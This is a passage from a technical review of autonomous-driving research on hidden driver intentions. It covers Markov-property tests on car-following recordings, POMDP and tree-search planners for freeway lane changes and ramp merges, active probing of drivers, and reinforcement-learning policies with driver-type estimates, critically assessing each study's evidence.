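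The guarantee applies only to correct beliefs. Sinha and colleagues point out that computing a belief requires a model of the world, which a learning program does not have at first. Gu and colleagues learn their model, starting from the assumption that other cars keep a constant speed, although the simulated cars accelerate, brake and change lanes. If a learned model is wrong about how drivers respond, two scenes that should stay separate may merge again.

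Even with a perfect model, exact solutions are practical only for small problems. Kaelbling and colleagues found their exact algorithm impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. Four drivers who may each yield or refuse make 16 combinations before the model includes their positions or speeds.

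## Statistical tests of whether human driving is Markov

A policy that ignores history loses something only if the history of real traffic contains useful information, and we can check this with recordings of real driving. In *Assessing Markov Property in Driving Behaviors*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) ran a statistical test for the Markov property on the recorded paths of individual vehicles, which they believe nobody had done before. They chose the simplest driving task, one car following another along a lane. Their state $X_t$ consists of the leader's speed, the follower's speed and the gap between them.

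The null hypothesis, which stands unless the data contradict it, is that the Markov property holds for these three numbers.

The test is based on conditional independence. Past and future gaps are nearly always related, since a car that was close a second ago will probably be close a second from now. Under the Markov property, the past and the future are independent once we know the present state, but a driver's reaction delay violates this condition.

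Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series*, devised the version of the test that Li and colleagues used. One neural network learns to predict each state from the state before it, and another learns to work backwards from each state to its predecessor. The test multiplies the forward error at one moment by the backward error from $q$ steps earlier, where $q$ is at least 2, and averages over the recording:

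$$S(q,\mu,\nu) = \frac{1}{T-q}\sum_{t}\Big[e^{i\mu^\top X_{t+q}} - \hat\varphi(\mu \mid X_{t+q-1})\Big]\Big[e^{i\nu^\top X_t} - \hat\psi(\nu \mid X_{t+1})\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of observations, and $\hat\varphi$ and $\hat\psi$ are the forward and backward predictions. If the series is Markov, the average should be close to zero. Each exponential oscillates with the state at a frequency set by $\mu$ or $\nu$, and trying many random frequencies lets the test detect nonlinear relationships as well as linear ones. The test rejects the Markov property if the largest average is bigger than chance would plausibly produce. When the series is Markov, the expected average is zero if either network is accurate, so a poor fit in one need not cause a false rejection.

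When a recording fails the test, the next step is to estimate its Markov order, which is the number of recent states, counting the present one, that together contain everything useful for prediction. An ordinary Markov process has order 1. Li and colleagues repeated the test with the last two states treated as one, then the last three, and so on, and took the first order that the test did not reject.

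### Results from two sets of recordings

The first dataset comes from self-driving cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran on a fixed route in 2019 and 2020. Other researchers had already extracted more than 70,000 car-following trajectories from it. Li and colleagues kept those longer than 70 seconds, which left 21 with an automated follower and 134 with a human one.

The second dataset, from the transport research group CATS Lab, comes from five cars driving in line on public roads in Florida. Two were Lincolns using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. These are the "automated vehicles" in the comparison, so the results are not evidence about full self-driving systems. Li and colleagues cut the drives into 120-second segments, 54 for the Lincolns and 61 for human followers.

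| Follower | Trajectories | Consistent with Markov, 0.01 level | Mean order (s) | Consistent with Markov, 0.05 level | Mean order (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft, automated | 21 | 81% | 1.48 | 71% | 1.81 |
| Lyft, human | 134 | 67% | 1.49 | 60% | 2.11 |
| CATS, cruise control | 54 | 54% | 1.74 | 33% | 2.63 |
| CATS, human | 61 | 31% | 3.18 | 25% | 4.13 |

At the 0.01 level, the test rejects only when chance would produce such a result less than 1% of the time. The 0.05 level requires less evidence, so more trajectories fail the test and the orders rise.

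If the test is well calibrated, about 1% of Markov trajectories should fail it at the 0.01 level. A third of the human trajectories in the Lyft data failed, as did more than two thirds of those in the CATS data. So a state consisting only of speeds and a gap is often incomplete, even for a task as simple as following another car.

The contrast between human and automated driving is weaker. In the Lyft data the mean orders are nearly the same, and the difference between 17 of 21 automated trajectories and 90 of 134 human ones would arise by chance about one time in five. In the CATS data the human mean order is significantly higher at both the 0.01 and 0.05 levels, but the difference in the share of Markov segments is clear only at the 0.01 level. At the 0.05 level the shares are 18 of 54 and 15 of 61, a difference that chance could easily explain.

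Even those comparisons wrongly treat the segments as independent. The CATS cars drove in the order human, Lincoln, Lincoln, human, human, so all 61 human segments come from the last two cars. Those drivers were also following traffic that the cruise-control cars had already affected. The standard deviation of the human orders at the 0.01 level is 3.67, larger than the mean, which suggests that a minority of segments with high orders raises the mean.

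### Memory that need not be the driver's

Li and colleagues interpret the higher orders as a sign that people use more past information when they decide. But other causes could produce the same rejections. For example, the state leaves out acceleration, so a follower who is already braking hard has the same state as one who is coasting at the same speed and distance, even though their previous readings would differ. In that case, adding acceleration to the state would fix the problem, and the driver need not be remembering anything.

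The state also includes the leader's speed. In the CATS drives, the first driver had instructions to speed up and slow down regularly, so knowing whether that car was speeding up a moment ago helps predict its next speed. The series could therefore fail a Markov test even if the follower had no memory.

Measurement errors also add dependence on the past to the data. Li and colleagues calculated the CATS speeds from satellite positions, so a reading that puts a car too far forward makes one speed too high and the next too low. The Lyft data had been filtered and smoothed, which blends each reading with its neighbours and can create dependence on the past or hide it. Cruise controllers have no hidden intentions, yet 46% of their segments failed the Markov test at the 0.01 level, so delays, filters or measurement errors can evidently cause many of the failures.

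Such errors may also explain the odd finding that human orders at the 0.01 level averaged 4.00 seconds in steady cruising but 2.78 seconds when the leader kept changing speed. The cruise-control cars showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues suggest that fast-changing traffic forces everyone to attend to the present. Errors may also make up more of the recorded variation in steady cruising, because so little else happens.

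### Passing the test is weak evidence

A trajectory that passes the test may still depend on the past, because it may be too short for the test to detect the dependence. The paper is unclear about how many data points its trajectories contain. It describes resampling to 10 Hz, "resulting in a 1-second interval", but readings at 10 Hz are a tenth of a second apart. If the interval was one second, a CATS segment has 120 data points and the Lyft trajectories have fewer than 100 on average. If it was a tenth of a second, there are ten times as many points, but a mean order of 3.18 steps would cover only about a third of a second. The paper gives its orders in seconds and treats order 1 as one second, which fits a one-second interval.

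That would give the test very little data. Zhou and colleagues simulated series of at least 500 observations whose true order was 3. With 500 observations and at the 0.05 level, the test correctly rejected order 1 in 95% of runs for a simple linear series but only 61% for one whose rules switched with the state. It rejected order 2 in only 26% and 16% of runs, respectively. With 100 observations it would presumably reject wrong orders less often, so some trajectories labelled Markov probably aren't, and some estimated orders are probably too low. The automated Lyft trajectories were also shorter than the human ones, averaging 78 seconds against 97, which by itself would lead more of them to pass the test.

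The test also assumes that the statistical properties of the series stay constant. A change in traffic partway through would violate this assumption. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks a weaker condition than full conditional independence, so it cannot detect some kinds of dependence, however long the recording.

Work on car-following models supports the view that recent history matters. The Intelligent Driver Model uses only the present scene. If it were correct apart from independent random disturbances, its errors would be uncorrelated over time. *Bayesian Calibration of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2022) let the errors persist over time, which made its simulated driving more realistic on a set of highway recordings. It found the past 5 seconds useful, while *Calibrating Car-Following Models via Bayesian Dynamic Regression* (2023) found the past 10 seconds useful. Neither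 figure directly measures a driver's memory, because persistent errors can also arise when a model misrepresents how drivers respond to the present scene.

All of this evidence comes from car-following. The CATS drivers were not allowed to overtake, and nobody in the tests had to decide whether to let another car in. Li and colleagues leave lane changes, turns and overtaking to future work. Merging could well violate the Markov property more often, but their results don't show whether it does.

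### Drivers without memory, data with memory

Li and colleagues test each trajectory alone, so their test can detect things that change during a recording, such as attention or intention, but not a trait that stays constant. This is the most important gap for learned policies, and it would remain even with perfect data and long recordings. A driver's preferred following distance, for example, stays roughly the same for two minutes, so it acts as a fixed part of the rules for that trajectory, and the networks inside the test learn those rules from the trajectory itself. A driver with an unusual but steady style can therefore pass the test, although that style is hidden from every other car on the road.

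A driving policy learns from data pooled from many drivers. Suppose that when the car in front touches its brakes, a cautious driver slows 90% of the time and a bold driver 20% of the time, and that each decision is independent of the driver's earlier ones. If a dataset contains equal numbers of both, without labels, the overall chance of slowing is 55%. But 82% of the drivers who slowed last time are cautious, so the chance that a driver in this group slows again is 77%. Among those who didn't slow last time, it is 28%. A driver's last response therefore strongly predicts the next one in the pooled data, even though it doesn't influence any driver's decision.

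In general, if $\theta$ stands for a driver's fixed style, the prediction from pooled data is

$$\Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, \text{past}) = \sum_\theta \Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, \theta)\,\Pr(\theta \mid x_t, \text{past})$$

Even when each driver's behavior is Markov, a prediction that averages over possible drivers can depend on the past, because past behavior helps identify which driver is being observed. This dependence disappears only if all drivers behave alike or the present scene already reveals the driver's style.

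Engineers commonly pool drivers, fitting a single set of car-following parameters to many of them. *Strengthening the Case for a Bayesian Approach to Car-following Model Calibration* (Abodo, Berthaume and colleagues, 2019) attributes this partly to slow computers and partly to having few recordings of each driver. The paper's method estimates separate parameters for each driver, even from little data, and it outperformed the industry's standard approaches on recordings of everyday driving. This is useful for traffic simulation, but a self-driving car that meets an unfamiliar driver at a ramp has no earlier recordings of that driver to fit.

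The Markov test can also be run on data pooled across people. Zhou and colleagues did this with six diabetes patients, fitting the networks across patients, and estimated an order of 4, in hourly steps. Some of that apparent memory could reflect lasting differences between patients. Li and colleagues did not run a pooled test on their drivers. Comparing a pooled result with their single-trajectory results would give a first estimate of how much history a policy needs just to identify the driver. This matters more for policies trained on recorded driving, because the data rarely include labels for driving style.

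### Hidden stages in recorded merges

The closest evidence for merging comes from Wang and colleagues, who described 789 courteous merges with three hidden states. They chose three by comparing models with 1 to 20 components, using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra parameters. The states follow the course of a merge. In the first, the merging car is anywhere from roughly level with the car behind the gap to about 12 metres ahead of it. In the second, the merging car slows to between 1.4 and 2.8 m/s and the distances between the cars settle into a narrow range. In the third, it speeds up again while the car behind leaves more room.

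To check that these states meant something, Wang and colleagues used them to predict the merging car's sideways speed from its forward speed, its speed relative to the car ahead and its distance from the car behind. The model that tracked how the hidden state changed from moment to moment had an average error of 0.059, about 9% lower than the 0.065 of a matching model that ignored the order of events.

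That gain is modest, and part of it may come from the choice of inputs. Neither model received the current sideways speed, which a real car's sensors would report and which probably carries much of the same information. The study also assumes, without testing this, that the hidden states form a Markov chain. It shows that a model with hidden stages fits congested, courteous merges well, but it does not show that drivers' minds work in three stages.

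### Scores for detecting missing information

Engineers also want to know how badly the observations fall short of being Markov, which a test of this kind doesn't measure. Mysore (2025) proposed a Markov Violation Score in *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning*. The score is based on correlations between observations two or more steps apart that remain after accounting for other recent observations, with longer delays given more weight. On three standard control exercises, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, the score was near zero when the program saw everything. It rose when Mysore hid important velocities or added noise that carried over from one step to the next.

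The score mostly missed noise drawn independently at each step, even when that noise ruined performance. This is a gap because averaging past readings helps reduce such noise. The score also relies on linear correlations, so it can miss nonlinear dependence.

Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the correlations with a prediction contest. A flexible model first predicts the next observation from the present observation and action. Two simpler models then try to predict what is left over, one using only the present and one using two earlier steps as well. The score is the share of the remaining error that history removes:

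$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{present}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{history}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{present}}}$$

with negative values set to zero. MSE is the mean squared error on data held back from fitting.

Mysore tried the method on 16 combinations of task and learning algorithm, adding noise that was increasingly correlated between steps. The score should rise with this correlation, but it rose in seven combinations and fell in eight. Mysore's explanation is that when observations contain few variables, the flexible first model fits the noise pattern itself, leaving no pattern for the second stage to detect. The score fell for all three algorithms on a pendulum task with three observed variables, the same number as in Li and colleagues' car-following state.

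It did better at spotting missing variables. When Mysore hid the velocities in the pole-balancing task, the score rose from 0 to 0.42. A memoryless policy then earned a reward of 43 out of 500, while one that also received the two previous observations earned the full 500. Two or three positions are enough to calculate a velocity, but would rarely be enough to tell whether a driver will yield.

Neither paper includes a driving task, and every task in them has one fixed set of physical rules, so the scores have never been tested on a mixture of drivers. The pole-balancing experiment also suggests that missing information can be almost undetectable in data from some policies. With the velocities hidden, the score was 0.42 on data from a trained policy but only 0.002 on data from a policy acting at random. Logs from a car that always hangs back at the ramp could have a similar problem, because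 they would contain few of the reactions that distinguish drivers who yield from drivers who don't.

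## Simulated planners that know, ignore or infer driver behaviour

A planner computes each action afresh from a model of traffic, so an experimenter can change its information about other drivers without changing the rest of the system. This is harder with a trained policy, because whatever it learned about other drivers is mixed into its weights. Sunberg and Kochenderfer varied a planner's information in this way for a car crossing a busy freeway, building on a smaller study, Sunberg, Ho and Kochenderfer's *The Value of Inferring the Internal State of Traffic Participants* (2017).

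The car starts in the rightmost lane of a four-lane freeway and must change lanes three times within 1,000 metres to reach the leftmost lane. The simulation covers the road from 50 metres behind the car to 50 metres ahead, with up to ten vehicles. Every 0.75 seconds the car can speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and it can stay in its lane or start moving left or right. It can also brake.

The other drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. Each driver has eight hidden parameters, which are the seven in the earlier table and the hardest braking the driver will impose on a new follower when changing lanes. The simulator draws each parameter uniformly at random between its timid and aggressive values. The car reads everyone's position and speed exactly.

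Sunberg and Kochenderfer recorded how often the car reached the left lane in time and how often a run was unsafe, meaning that some vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or dropped below 15 m/s. The planner earns 1 for reaching the lane and loses $\lambda$ for unsafe events, so a higher $\lambda$ makes it more cautious. They ran each planner 5,000 times at each of five values of $\lambda$, from 0.5 to 8, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Plotting success against safety across these values gives a curve for each planner, and one planner is better than another if it succeeds more often at the same level of safety.

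### Estimating a driver's style with particles

Three of the planners estimate driving style with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a large collection of guesses. Each guess, or particle, is a complete set of the eight hidden numbers, and the filter keeps 5,000 of them for each car. At every time step the filter does the following:

1. It draws 5,000 guesses from the current collection, picking those with higher weights more often.
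2. It simulates the driver for 0.75 seconds under each guess, including a random nudge to the acceleration.
3. It compares the predicted speed with the measured one. A perfect match earns the full weight, and the weight falls steadily to zero as the error grows. For a normal driver, an error of 0.35 m/s halves the weight and an error of 0.7 m/s removes it.
4. If the guess put the car in the wrong sideways position, the filter multiplies the weight by 0.05.

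This approximates Bayes' rule. Suppose a driver speeds up where a timid driver would have braked. Guesses with a long desired time gap predict too low a speed, so the next draw removes most of them. The remaining guesses may still have any value for politeness, because politeness affects only lane changes and the driver has not yet faced one.

### One search method, six levels of knowledge

All the planners look ahead with Monte Carlo tree search. The program simulates one possible future after another, up to 40 steps (30 seconds) ahead, and keeps an average score for each action it has tried. At each point in a simulated future it picks the action with the highest value of

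$$Q(b,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(b)}{N(b,a)}}$$

Here $Q(b,a)$ is the average score of action $a$ so far, $N(b)$ counts the simulated futures that have passed through this point, and $N(b,a)$ counts those that took action $a$. The first term favours actions that have scored well, and the second favours actions the search has rarely tried. The constant $c$ sets the balance between them.

Speeds and positions vary continuously, so no simulated future would repeat exactly, and the search would branch widely without looking far ahead. The program therefore limits how many different outcomes can follow an action. After 1,000 tries, the maximum for one decision, the limit is about nine.

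The planners differ in how the other drivers behave inside these simulated futures:

| Planner | Driving style in the simulated futures |
|---|---|
| All-normal | Every driver has the normal values |
| Fresh-noise | Every driver gets a new random style at each step |
| Average-estimate | Each driver has the filter's average values, with no uncertainty |
| QMDP | Styles come from the filter's belief, and the car knows them from the next step |
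| POMCPOW | Styles come from the filter's belief and stay hidden, so the car must keep inferring them |
| All-knowing | Every driver has the true values |

POMCPOW is an approximate POMDP planning algorithm that attaches a small particle belief to each node in the search tree. No real car could run the all-knowing planner, but its results show roughly how much better a car could do if it knew every driver's style.

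### What knowing the style is worth

The 2017 study measured that potential gain on a version of the task with no distance limit, in which the car had to reach the left lane as quickly as possible. Each setting had 500 runs. When driver traits were independent and both planners averaged 0.5 hard brakes per run, the all-knowing planner reached the lane in half the time the all-normal planner took, saving 9.0 seconds. When both had to average 10 seconds, the all-knowing planner caused half as many hard brakes, a reduction of 0.40 per run.

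In the later study, the all-normal planner was overconfident. It often reached the left lane but caused many unsafe runs. The fresh-noise planner could be very safe, but it did not succeed in more than 80% of runs at any value of $\lambda$. Compared with these baselines, POMCPOW typically either halved the rate of unsafe runs or raised the success rate by half, for example from 50% to 75%.

The average-estimate planner usually beat both baselines but was still overconfident. The average can differ from every likely driving style. If the filter is evenly split between a timid driver and an aggressive one, the average is a normal driver, who would slow slightly for a merging car in the earlier example, but the real driver might well speed up. QMDP, which avoids this problem by scoring each action against many possible styles, did better.

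POMCPOW outperformed QMDP only in some conditions, because on this freeway the car could learn about the other drivers without sacrificing other goals to do so. POMCPOW's remaining advantage comes from accounting for uncertainty several steps ahead.

Raising the penalty for unsafe events led to more unsafe runs at one point on the all-normal curve and one on the average-estimate curve, even though the number of hard brakes per kilometre fell. Sunberg and Kochenderfer suggest that the more cautious plan kept the car on the road longer, which gave it more chances to cause hard braking that its inaccurate model failed to predict.

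### When one trait reveals the others

How much the better planners gained depended on whether driver traits were correlated. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulated three populations of drivers, and each trait had the same range in all three. In one population, the eight traits were independent. In another, a single number for aggressiveness determined all eight. In the third, the traits had a correlation of 0.75.

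When a single number determined all of a driver's traits, the average-estimate planner, QMDP and POMCPOW all performed almost as well as the all-knowing planner. Sunberg and colleagues had already found the reason in 2017. Simulated drivers spend most of their time near their desired speed, so that trait is easy to measure, while the traits that determine how they react to a car cutting in are hard to measure. In the fully correlated population, a driver who settles at about 36 m/s is three quarters of the way from timid to aggressive, and so must want a time gap of 1.25 seconds and have a politeness of 0.25. If the traits are independent, a planner can't infer anything about politeness from that speed.

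When driver traits were independent, QMDP clearly beat the average-estimate planner and POMCPOW clearly beat QMDP, but all three fell well short of the all-knowing planner. In the 2017 study, planning with beliefs closed about half of the gap to the all-knowing planner, while planning on the single most likely style hardly improved on the all-normal planner. That comparison may overstate the benefit of planning with beliefs, since the belief planner simulated 2,500 futures per decision and the others only 500.

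Neither study measured how strongly these traits go together in real drivers. Until someone does, designers can't tell from the simulations whether a simple estimate of each driver is good enough or the car needs full POMDP planning.

### Assuming too narrow a range of drivers

The planners in these comparisons were given the true range of each trait, which a real car would not have. Sunberg and Kochenderfer therefore widened or narrowed the true range around the normal values without changing the range the planners assumed. When they doubled the true range, for example, desired time gaps ran from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, but the planners still assumed 1.0 to 2.0.

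Every planner performed worse when the real range was wider than the assumed one, and the gap to the all-knowing planner grew. When the real range was narrower, performance fell very little.

The particle filter helps explain the difference because it can only reweight guesses it already has. If no guess contains a time gap of 0.6 seconds, the filter can at best estimate 1.0 for a driver who keeps that gap, however long the car observes them, and the car will plan for more room than it gets. If the range is too wide, some of the initial guesses match no driver, but observations remove them. Similar drivers also make the task easier, which hides some of the harm from assuming too much variety. Sunberg and Kochenderfer recommend choosing a range wider than the designer expects to need.

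Mistakes about correlation did less harm. Planners that wrongly assumed independent or fully correlated traits got worse only gradually.

### Limits of the freeway experiment

The simulated drivers never crash, and the program also removes any action that would lead the car into a collision. Sunberg and Kochenderfer defend this by arguing that a real car would probably have a separate system for preventing crashes. The halving therefore applies to hard braking and very slow driving, and crashes might not fall in the same proportion.

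The filter and the planners also use the same equations as the simulated drivers, so only the eight numbers are unknown. No setting of those numbers describes a driver who looks at a phone for three seconds and then brakes late. The simulated drivers have fixed styles and no changing intentions, such as a decision to close a particular gap. Sunberg and Kochenderfer expect planning around intentions to help even more, but did not test this.

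### From noisy sensors to yielding drivers

Engineers had used POMDPs for lane changes before, mainly to cope with imperfect sensors. Ulbrich and Maurer's *Probabilistic Online POMDP Decision Making for Lane Changes in Fully Automated Driving* describes a planner for Leonie, a research car that drove itself on the inner ring road of Braunschweig, Germany. The state consisted of three yes-or-no facts: whether a lane change was possible, whether it would help, and whether one was already under way. The planner decided in less than 10 milliseconds.

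In a test on 300 seconds of city driving, Leonie planned lane changes without carrying them out. Its estimates of whether a change was possible had a correlation of 0.889 with the judgements of three human experts, against 0.884 for a simpler method that smoothed the sensor-based scores. The POMDP's main benefit was that it changed its decision much less often. In *Decision Making for Automated Vehicles in Merging Situations*, a thesis project at Volvo, Nilsson (2014) used a POMDP for a different sensor problem, in which the hidden fact was whether a detected object was really a car.

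Later merge planners tried to infer whether another driver would yield. Kruse, Yel and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-Aware Online Merge Planning with Learned Driver Behavior*, used the cooperation rule of Bouton and colleagues and a particle filter that estimates the cooperation level of the driver behind the gap. POMCPOW then planned the merge. They compared this with planners that always assumed cooperation or always assumed refusal, and with a rule-based driver that ignored the question. Each strategy had 500 runs, half with a fully cooperative driver and half with one who never yielded. The table gives the share of runs with hard braking:

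| Strategy | Cooperative driver | Uncooperative driver |
|---|---|---|
| Infer cooperation | 0% | 0% |
| Assume refusal | 0% | 0% |
| Assume cooperation | 0.4% | 65.2% |
| Rule-based driver | 4.0% | 100% |

The planner that assumed the other driver would cooperate was clearly dangerous, but the one that inferred whether the driver would cooperate was no safer than the one that assumed refusal. The ramp car started ahead of the other driver, and both were on course to reach the merge point at the same time. The planner that assumed refusal accelerated and merged in front, which also made the merge quicker when the other driver was cooperative. In the dense traffic that Bouton and colleagues simulated, there would often be no gap to accelerate into, so assuming refusal could leave the car stuck on the ramp.

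Arbabi and colleagues tested more varied merges, with four to seven vehicles, drivers ranging from timid to aggressive, and position errors of about a metre. They used a recurrent network instead of a particle filter to estimate a distribution over each driver's hidden traits from past movements. Their baselines were similar to Sunberg and Kochenderfer's, but they added a rule-based planner that merged only when the car behind was far enough away. They tested every planner on the same 100 random scenarios.

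The rule-based planner never caused a safety violation, but it was the slowest to merge. The planner with the learned belief also reached zero violations, and it merged almost as quickly as an all-knowing planner. A planner that could not learn about individual drivers stayed overcautious, no matter how long it searched. One that assumed every driver was normal collected less reward once it simulated more than 16 futures per decision. Arbabi and colleagues suggest that overconfidence caused this drop, since more search only fits the plan more closely to a wrong model.

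QMDP did nearly as well as the full belief planner. Arbabi and colleagues conclude that deliberately gathering information offered no significant advantage, on average, in this merge.

They also staged a merge in which a normal driver turned aggressive after three seconds. The planner's car had been speeding up to merge in front, but when the gap began to close, it braked to a stop near the end of the merging zone and let the other driver pass. In this one demonstration, continually updating its belief with new observations let the planner adapt to a change in the driver's behaviour.

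Two problems would prevent a real car from using the system as it stands. The network predicted near-collisions badly because its training data contained none, so the designers had to add a penalty that kept the car away from them. The program was also too slow, taking about 30 seconds to compute a decision that the car may need to make every second. Each decision in the staged merges used 150 simulated futures, and each of those took about 200 milliseconds on a desktop processor.

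### Probing other drivers

In these simulations the car could usually learn enough by watching. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, studied cases where watching reveals little and the car has to provoke a reaction. The hidden fact was whether the other driver was attentive or distracted. Solving the full POMDP was too slow, so they gave the car a direct reward for reducing its uncertainty:

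$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}}, \qquad H(b) = -\sum_{\varphi} b(\varphi)\log b(\varphi)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the belief, which is zero when one possibility has probability 1 and highest when both are equally likely. The last term rewards ordinary driving goals such as avoiding a collision, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily those goals are weighted relative to gaining information.

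To choose a manoeuvre, the car predicts how each type of driver would respond, using a model in which drivers act to maximise their own reward. Sadigh and colleagues learned the reward's weights from people in a driving simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. A manoeuvre is most informative when attentive and distracted drivers would respond to it very differently.

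In the worked merge, where 70% of drivers yield, the entropy is 0.88 bits, and one nudge reduces it to an average of 0.43. This reduction measures how much the car learns, whether or not the information is useful. If half of all drivers yielded, a nudge would reveal slightly more, 0.53 bits instead of 0.46, but the one-nudge plan would lose 1.5 per attempt, so the car should give up at once. A full POMDP planner would take this into account, whereas here the result depends on how the designer sets $\lambda$.

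The method produced recognisable driving behaviour without specific instructions. On a highway, the car edged into the other driver's lane or braked slightly in front of them, and at an intersection it inched forward. Attentive drivers in the simulation made room or changed speed, while distracted ones carried on.

Sadigh and colleagues then tested the method on eight people aged 21 to 26, who used a steering wheel and pedals in a simple two-dimensional simulator. Each person drove attentively in some runs and played a game on a phone in others. Averaged over runs with and without probing, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing made the estimates more accurate for both groups. The differences were highly statistically significant, but the analysis used many moments from each drive and only eight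 people, so it is weak evidence about how other drivers would react.

Once the car had inferred that a driver was distracted, it moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or reversed to make space at the intersection. But probing is riskiest with distracted drivers, who may not react in time, and the car cannot identify them until it has started probing. Sadigh and colleagues also assumed that a driver's state stays fixed, although they note that a defensive driver might become aggressive when probed. They did not test whether people would accept probing from a car.

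A more accurate belief is useful only if it improves the driving. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* that probing also made the car more efficient. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) found better overall performance than with passive learning, but only in simulation and again with a fixed model of the human driver.

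People may not respond to every kind of probe. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (2024), 19 people in a driving simulator had to decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming automated car. Their decisions changed when the car briefly slowed down, but not when it briefly sped up. Arbabi and colleagues give speeding up towards the merging zone as an example of a probe that would separate normal from aggressive drivers. If drivers on the main road also ignore it, the merging car will learn little and may mistake an ordinary driver for an aggressive one. However, the study did not include merges, where drivers may respond differently.

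### Using a trained network to shorten the search

Planning over beliefs takes time that a moving car may not have. *HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) reduced the search by adding a neural network, trained with reinforcement learning, that estimates the future reward from each belief the planner reaches. The program runs the network ten times with random parts switched off and measures confidence by how closely the estimates agree. When confidence is high, the planner accepts the estimate and searches no further. On a clear road, for example, it may need to look only one step ahead before deciding to accelerate.

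On average, HyPlan examined about 16 beliefs per decision, compared with 543 for a similar planner without the network. Pfaffmann and colleagues tested both in CARLA, a driving simulator, on about 23,000 dangerous pedestrian crossings based on a German accident study. They also tested LEADER, an earlier planner that uses learning to direct its search towards critical situations, and the network alone.

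| Method | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search without the network | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| LEADER | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| Network alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan needed about 40% less computing time than LEADER. Its crash rate was only slightly lower, but it had half as many near misses. It was also the slowest to reach its goal, so some of the improvement may come from more cautious driving rather than better planning.

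The shortcut depends on the network's confidence being justified. Pfaffmann and colleagues corrected the confidence scores using a separate set of scenes. Without this correction, the planner stopped searching too early, and that version was the fastest but the least safe.

The hidden facts in these tests were where pedestrians were heading and whether one was behind a parked car, so the results do not show how well HyPlan would infer that another driver means to yield.

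## Reinforcement learning in simulated merges with hidden driver types

Reinforcement learning does most of a planner's computation during training. The trained policy needs only milliseconds to choose an action, but it doesn't use a model of traffic to do so, so it can respond to another driver's intentions only if its inputs contain some evidence of them.

Many policies still receive only the current scene. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines highway driving as an MDP and gives the policy 29 numbers. These cover the positions, speeds and headings of the car and its four nearest neighbours, plus a few facts about lanes and the desired speed. The numbers come from the simulator without sensor error. The tests include surrounding drivers with different styles, but none of the 29 numbers describes a driver's style.

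Designers can add an estimate of each driver's type, keep a history, or train the policy with a teacher that sees the simulator's full state. Researchers have tried all three in simulated traffic, though few experiments change only one thing at a time.

### An explicit estimate of cooperation

Bouton and colleagues trained three policies in their dense merge, where each driver has a hidden cooperation level. They used deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network. One policy received only positions and speeds. Another also received the true cooperation levels, and the third received positions, speeds and the filter's estimate of the probability that each driver was cooperative. They also tested tree-search planners that either knew the true levels or assumed the same level for every driver. Each method attempted 1,000 merges, with 10 to 14 cars on a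 150-metre main road.

| Method | Information about cooperation | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | None | 2% |
| Learned policy | Estimated probability | about 0.6% |
| Learned policy | True level | about 0.6% |
| Tree search | Same assumed level for everyone | well over 1% |
| Tree search | True level | 0% |

The plain policy crashed about 20 times, and the policy with estimates of driver type crashed about 6 times. The choice of test scenarios can't explain a difference that large, although two training runs of the same method can also differ. The estimates were as useful as the true driver types, even though the filter recognises only fully cooperative and fully uncooperative drivers. The filter had an advantage because it used the same equations as the simulated drivers.

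Some of the crashes come from imperfect learning rather than missing information. The policy that knew every driver's cooperation level still crashed in about 0.6% of merges, while the planner with the same knowledge never crashed. Bouton and colleagues write that any of these policies would need a separate safety mechanism on a real road.

The plain policy also did surprisingly well against the planners. It crashed less often than the planners that assumed the same cooperation level for every driver, and it hit the 50-second time limit less often than any planner, including the one that was given the drivers' true cooperation levels. Bouton and colleagues suggest that the network learned to infer cooperation in its hidden layers. Since the policy had no memory, it could only have used clues in the current scene, such as a driver travelling more slowly than the car ahead. Such clues appear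 only after a driver has started to yield.

The driver mix could also explain the result. The policy learned from three million examples of the same mix used in the tests, while the planners that did not know the driver types relied on false assumptions about the mix. The planner that assumed everyone would cooperate merged fastest, and the one that assumed nobody would was slowest and timed out most often. None of the planners maintained a belief over driver types, so the comparison does not show that learning beats planning under uncertainty.

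When Bouton and colleagues started training in dense traffic, the policy learned to stay on the ramp, which avoids every collision. They had to begin with lighter traffic, where merging is easier, and then raise the density.

### Driver classification and a safety controller

*Reinforcement Learning with Latent State Inference for Autonomous On-ramp Merging* (Tabrizian, Huang and Wei, 2024) reports a larger improvement. In its simulation, a car joins a five-lane highway on which half of the drivers are "aggressive" and half "cooperative". One network chooses the car's acceleration and another decides when to change lanes. The full system adds a classifier that labels each surrounding driver and a safety controller that can overrule both driving networks. The full system succeeded in 99.90% of 1,000 test runs, compared with 90.88% for a baseline without the classifier or the safety controller.

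It is unclear how much of that gain comes from knowing the drivers' types. The full system never collided, and it failed only in a few runs where the car did not merge in time. To prevent collisions, the safety controller projects the cars one step ahead before each action, assuming that the others hold their speed, and brakes or cancels the lane change if the cars would come too close. The controller doesn't use the drivers' types, so it could have produced much of the improvement alone.

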